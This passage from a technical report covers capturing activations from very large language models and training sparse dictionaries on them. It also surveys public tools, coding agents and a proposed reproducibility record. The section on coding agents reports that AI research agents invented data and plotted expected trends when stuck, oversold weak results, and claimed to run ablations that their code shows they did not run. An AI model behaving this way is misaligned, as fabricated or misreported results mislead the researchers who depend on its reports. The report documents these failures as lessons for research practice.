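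Goodfire therefore used SGLang, an open-source inference server, a program that runs a model efficiently for many requests at once. In February 2026, Goodfire described how SGLang's shortcuts make capture harder and how its own engineers changed a copy of the program to deal with them.

The server joins tokens from unrelated documents into one batch to keep the GPUs busy. For example, documents of 300, 500 and 200 tokens become 1,000 consecutive rows. Goodfire stores a record of the documents and their lengths with each batch, and a separate program later splits the batch back into documents.

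The server also splits long documents into chunks to limit memory use. If it cuts a 10,000-token document into chunks of 4,000, the activations arrive in three separate captures. The 100th token of the third chunk is token 8,100 of the document, so Goodfire's program adds the chunk's starting position to the position within the chunk. The program must also distinguish between processing input and generating text, because some of SGLang's internal fields mean different things in the two cases.

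Kimi K2 Thinking runs on eight GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights, so at many points in a layer each GPU has only part of the result. Goodfire captures the residual stream just after the MLP has added to it, when the GPUs have already combined their results. Every GPU then has the same complete vector, so Goodfire can save one copy without reassembling parts.

**Transfers that stall the model.** Copying activations to the computer's main memory is slow, and the model would have to wait for each copy to finish. Goodfire splits the job into three stages that run at their own speeds:

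1. The GPU copies each activation to a reserved area of its own memory, which is quick, and adds a small note to a queue about where the copy is and which tokens it covers.
2. A second process waits for a signal that the copy is complete, then moves it to main memory while the model continues.
3. A third process sorts the activations by document, compresses them and writes them to disk.

Goodfire also simplified the task by using only existing text, which let it leave out CUDA graphs. These are pre-recorded sequences of GPU instructions that servers often use, mostly to speed up generation, and they make it difficult to add code that captures only some activations.

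Goodfire later used the same modified server to steer Kimi's chain of thought as the model wrote it. Steering a model split across GPUs requires changing the activations on every GPU, whereas capturing them requires reading only one of the identical copies.

### What a silent matching error would do

If a bug matched every activation to the next token in the text instead of its own, the error would affect the features' labels. The features themselves, the unexplained variance and L0 would stay the same, because the training algorithm doesn't use the tokens.

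In misaligned records, a feature that fires on names of cities would seem to fire on whatever follows them, such as a comma or the word "is". The labelling model might give it the plausible but wrong label "punctuation after place names". The label could even pass an automatic scoring test, because the test passages would come from the same records. Anyone who then ran the feature on correctly aligned new text would find that the label didn't fit.

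If the program made irregular errors, such as occasionally assigning one document's activations to another, some of a good feature's top passages would be unrelated to the rest. With enough of these errors, the feature would appear to have no pattern, and the team might discard it as uninterpretable.

A matching error can also change the features themselves if the team filters by position. Many teams leave out the first token of each passage because it has massive activations. If the positions were wrong, they would leave out ordinary tokens and train on the ones with massive activations.

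Capturing each GPU's partial result would be even worse. The dictionary might reconstruct those partial vectors very well, even though they never appear in the complete residual stream. The team would probably discover the mistake only when it put a reconstruction back into the running model and the predictions became far less accurate.

A team can catch most of these errors before the full harvest by running a few hundred passages one at a time through a slow, simple implementation and comparing the vectors with the server's, token by token. It can then send the server the same passages in large mixed batches, including some passages long enough for the server to split, and repeat the comparison. Small numerical differences are normal, but a server vector that matches the reference vector for a neighbouring token better than the one for its own token suggests an error.

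### Which public tools work above 70 billion parameters?

| Software | Use | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|
| sparsify (EleutherAI) | trains TopK dictionaries and transcoders | 8B |
| Llamascopium (OpenMOSS) | trains, analyses and displays many kinds of dictionary | 8B |
| SAELens | trains dictionaries on activations from any source | no example above 70B known |
| vLLM-Lens | captures activations and steers | 1 trillion |
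| NNsight with NDIF | reads and changes activations on a remote model | 405B |
| Neuronpedia | hosts dictionaries, labels and steering | 70B |

*Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes EleutherAI's library, which computes activations during training and stores none, so disk space doesn't limit training. The library doesn't yet measure how much a dictionary's reconstruction changes the model's predictions, so users have to write that test themselves.

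EleutherAI presents this design as a way to handle very large models, but its largest example uses Llama 3 8B. One command trains a dictionary for every second layer of that model on eight GPUs, using at most 48 GB of memory on each. It loads the model in 8-bit precision to save memory, so the dictionaries describe a slightly altered model, and anyone who publishes them should disclose this.

OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* describes the current version of its library, formerly called Language-Model-SAEs. The library can split both training and analysis across many GPUs, which suits dictionaries with millions of features. However, the wrapper in OpenMOSS's guide puts a full copy of the language model on each GPU and splits only the text between them, which isn't possible with a model the size of R1. OpenMOSS has published dictionary suites for Llama 3.1 8B and, more recently, Qwen3-1.7B.

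The standard SAELens script works with models in TransformerLens, a research library, but its trainer accepts a stream of activation vectors from any program, so activations can be collected with other software. SAELens also supplies a buffer that shuffles activations from different documents, sends half of them to the trainer and then refills.

TransformerLens is much slower than some other tools. Cooney timed several on a 30-billion-parameter model, capturing one layer while it answered 1,000 prompts. vLLM-Lens was about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens and eight times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library. It was about 20% slower than the same server without capture. Cooney ran the tests on the cluster for which he had optimized vLLM-Lens, which he notes may favour it. A forthcoming version of NNsight was about as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU.

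vLLM-Lens comes from the UK government's software account under the MIT licence, and it is the strongest public tool for very large models. It adds capture and steering to vLLM, another leading inference server, and it solves the same bookkeeping problems as Goodfire's private version of SGLang. Cooney used it to run three lie-detection classifiers on 371 samples with each of these models:

| Model | Parameters | H100s | Time |
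|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

This shows that outsiders can read activations from the largest open models without writing their own server, but not that they can train a dictionary that way, since 371 samples are a tiny fraction of what training needs. vLLM-Lens also reads only the residual stream, so it would need changes to supply activations for a transcoder.

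An obvious approach is to capture activations with vLLM-Lens and pass them to SAELens. A team would have to write the code that connects the two, including storage for activations the trainer can't use immediately. Nobody appears to have published a dictionary made this way. A team with limited time should probably still try it before writing its own server modifications from scratch, as Goodfire did.

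### Access without GPUs

Researchers without GPUs can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the service with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. NDIF gives researchers free access to several sizes of Llama 3.1 and to "DeepSeek-R1 models", which may mean only the distilled ones.

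NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among its models and offers to load others on demand, including particular checkpoints. Researchers use the NNsight library to write ordinary Python on their own computers, specifying which activations to read or change. NDIF runs these instructions on a shared copy of the model and returns the results. In October 2025, NDIF also opened a public test of Workbench, which lets people explore a 405B model without writing code.

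NDIF is well suited to checking a feature that somebody else has published, because a reviewer needs only the feature's direction and a few hundred prompts to repeat a steering experiment. Training a dictionary takes much more data and GPU time. Goodfire's harvest of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking filled 33 TB. Collecting that much through NDIF would occupy shared GPUs for hundreds of hours, and downloading it would take about three days on a one-gigabit connection. NDIF isn't known to have supported a harvest of that size.

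On Neuronpedia's website, users can search Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, run their own prompts and steer the model, and anyone can download the labels. Neuronpedia called it "our biggest model yet" in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, when it added the model in November 2025. Requests could include up to four prompts of 256 tokens each, which is enough for a short question but usually not for a reasoning model's chain of thought. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* still listed the dictionary in 2026.

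Goodfire's hosted service, Ember, no longer runs. It let users describe a behaviour in a short prompt, then suggested features and strengths to produce it. People who use the downloadable files have to find suitable features and strengths themselves. Goodfire now sells Silico, a platform with an agent that plans and runs experiments, according to the company's *Build AI models the way you write software*. In May 2026, users still had to contact Goodfire for access.

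A review that depends on a hosted service can become impossible to repeat when the service closes. Researchers should therefore save the feature directions, prompts, strengths and raw outputs, and check that the experiment also runs from the downloaded files.

### How much can coding agents do?

Interpretability tools have become easier to use, and some AI agents now come with instructions for them. Nous Research's Hermes agent, for example, includes a guide to training dictionaries in SAELens. The most detailed account of using such agents in practice is Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, from October 2025.

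In one trial, Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, a dictionary for a genomics model, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and some example code, and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one for ribosomal RNA that researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported. The agent was searching a finished dictionary, which is much easier than making one.

Giving agents a live notebook helped more than any other change. A notebook runs code in small pieces and keeps the results in memory, so an agent can load the model once instead of reloading it after every trivial mistake, as it must with ordinary scripts. This saves a lot of time when the model is large.

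Goodfire found that its agents were too optimistic about their results. When an agent couldn't fix a bug or download a dataset, it sometimes invented data and plotted the trend it expected. Agents described weak results as meaningful, or highlighted the one success in 100 attempts. They also accepted results that were obviously too good, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug.

A second model's review catches some of these errors. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment written by Claude Sonnet 4. But Goodfire still named human checking as the main bottleneck. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that reported running ablations (experiments that remove part of a model) when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker says researchers can't yet reliably evaluate the agents that might do the checking.

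Agents may already label features about as well as people do. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a manual review of automatic labels for 50 features of a Gemma 2 dictionary, in which 38% of the labels were too broad, too narrow, wrong or otherwise faulty. An agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model matched the scores of Delphi, EleutherAI's simpler labelling software. Human experts scored lower than both. Either the experts' labels were worse or the scoring method rewards the wrong thing. Chen's discovery of a scoring shortcut makes the second explanation more plausible.

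Cooney found that coding agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals but could add new capture points to vLLM-Lens fairly easily. This suggests that agents do better at capturing activations once an engineer has built the difficult part. An agent that too readily assumes its code works is also a risk here, because a mismatch between activations and tokens produces no error message and can still yield convincing labels.

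Goodfire expected many of these faults to fade as models improved, and the agents of late 2026 are considerably more capable than the ones it described. There is no known published test in which an agent collected activations from a frontier-scale model and trained a sound dictionary without expert help. For now, one experienced researcher with agents can probably do coding that used to take a small team. A beginner with agents can produce a dictionary but may be unable to tell whether it is wrong.

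### A minimum record

A community dictionary is checkable only if its trainer publishes enough for a stranger to repeat the work and recognise a mistake. The following would be a reasonable minimum:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | a hash of every weight file, the numerical precision and the version of the serving software |
| Data | the exact datasets and revisions, number of tokens, passage length and any tokens left out |
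| Seeds | the seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data, for every run |
| Code | the exact revision, the full settings, and the layer and point of capture |
| Training logs | loss, unexplained variance, L0 and dead features over time, including for discarded runs |
| Removed features | the number of each feature, the reason for removal, and whether the trainer deleted or blanked it |
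| Known faults | a dated list, with hashes of the faulty and corrected files |

Software publishers routinely provide hashes (checksums) for their files. The download page for *vLLM-lens*, for example, lists a hash for each file and a signed statement identifying the source code revision that produced it. People who train dictionaries could publish both.

Existing tools produce much of the rest automatically. OpenMOSS's software saves the settings and logs the main measures, and SAELens' *Training SAEs* includes the seed among its settings. Its example sets the seed to 42, as does the data-shuffling example in OpenMOSS's guide. Two teams that copy the SAELens example with the same model and width might therefore accidentally start from identical weights.

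Developers can list the features they remove without revealing anything dangerous. Goodfire named only broad categories of filtered features, but a list of feature numbers, without the directions, would let reviewers see exactly which features are missing.

The record should also include a small reference sample, perhaps 100 passages of 100 tokens each, with the tokens, activations and resulting feature strengths. The activations would take about 143 MB for a model with a residual stream as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking's. A user who got different feature strengths from the same activations would know that the dictionary file or its settings were wrong. A user whose copy of the model gave different activations would know to check the layer, the checkpoint and whether the tokens match before interpreting any feature. Even someone who can't run R1 could then easily detect a faulty upload like Goodfire's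 first R1 file.
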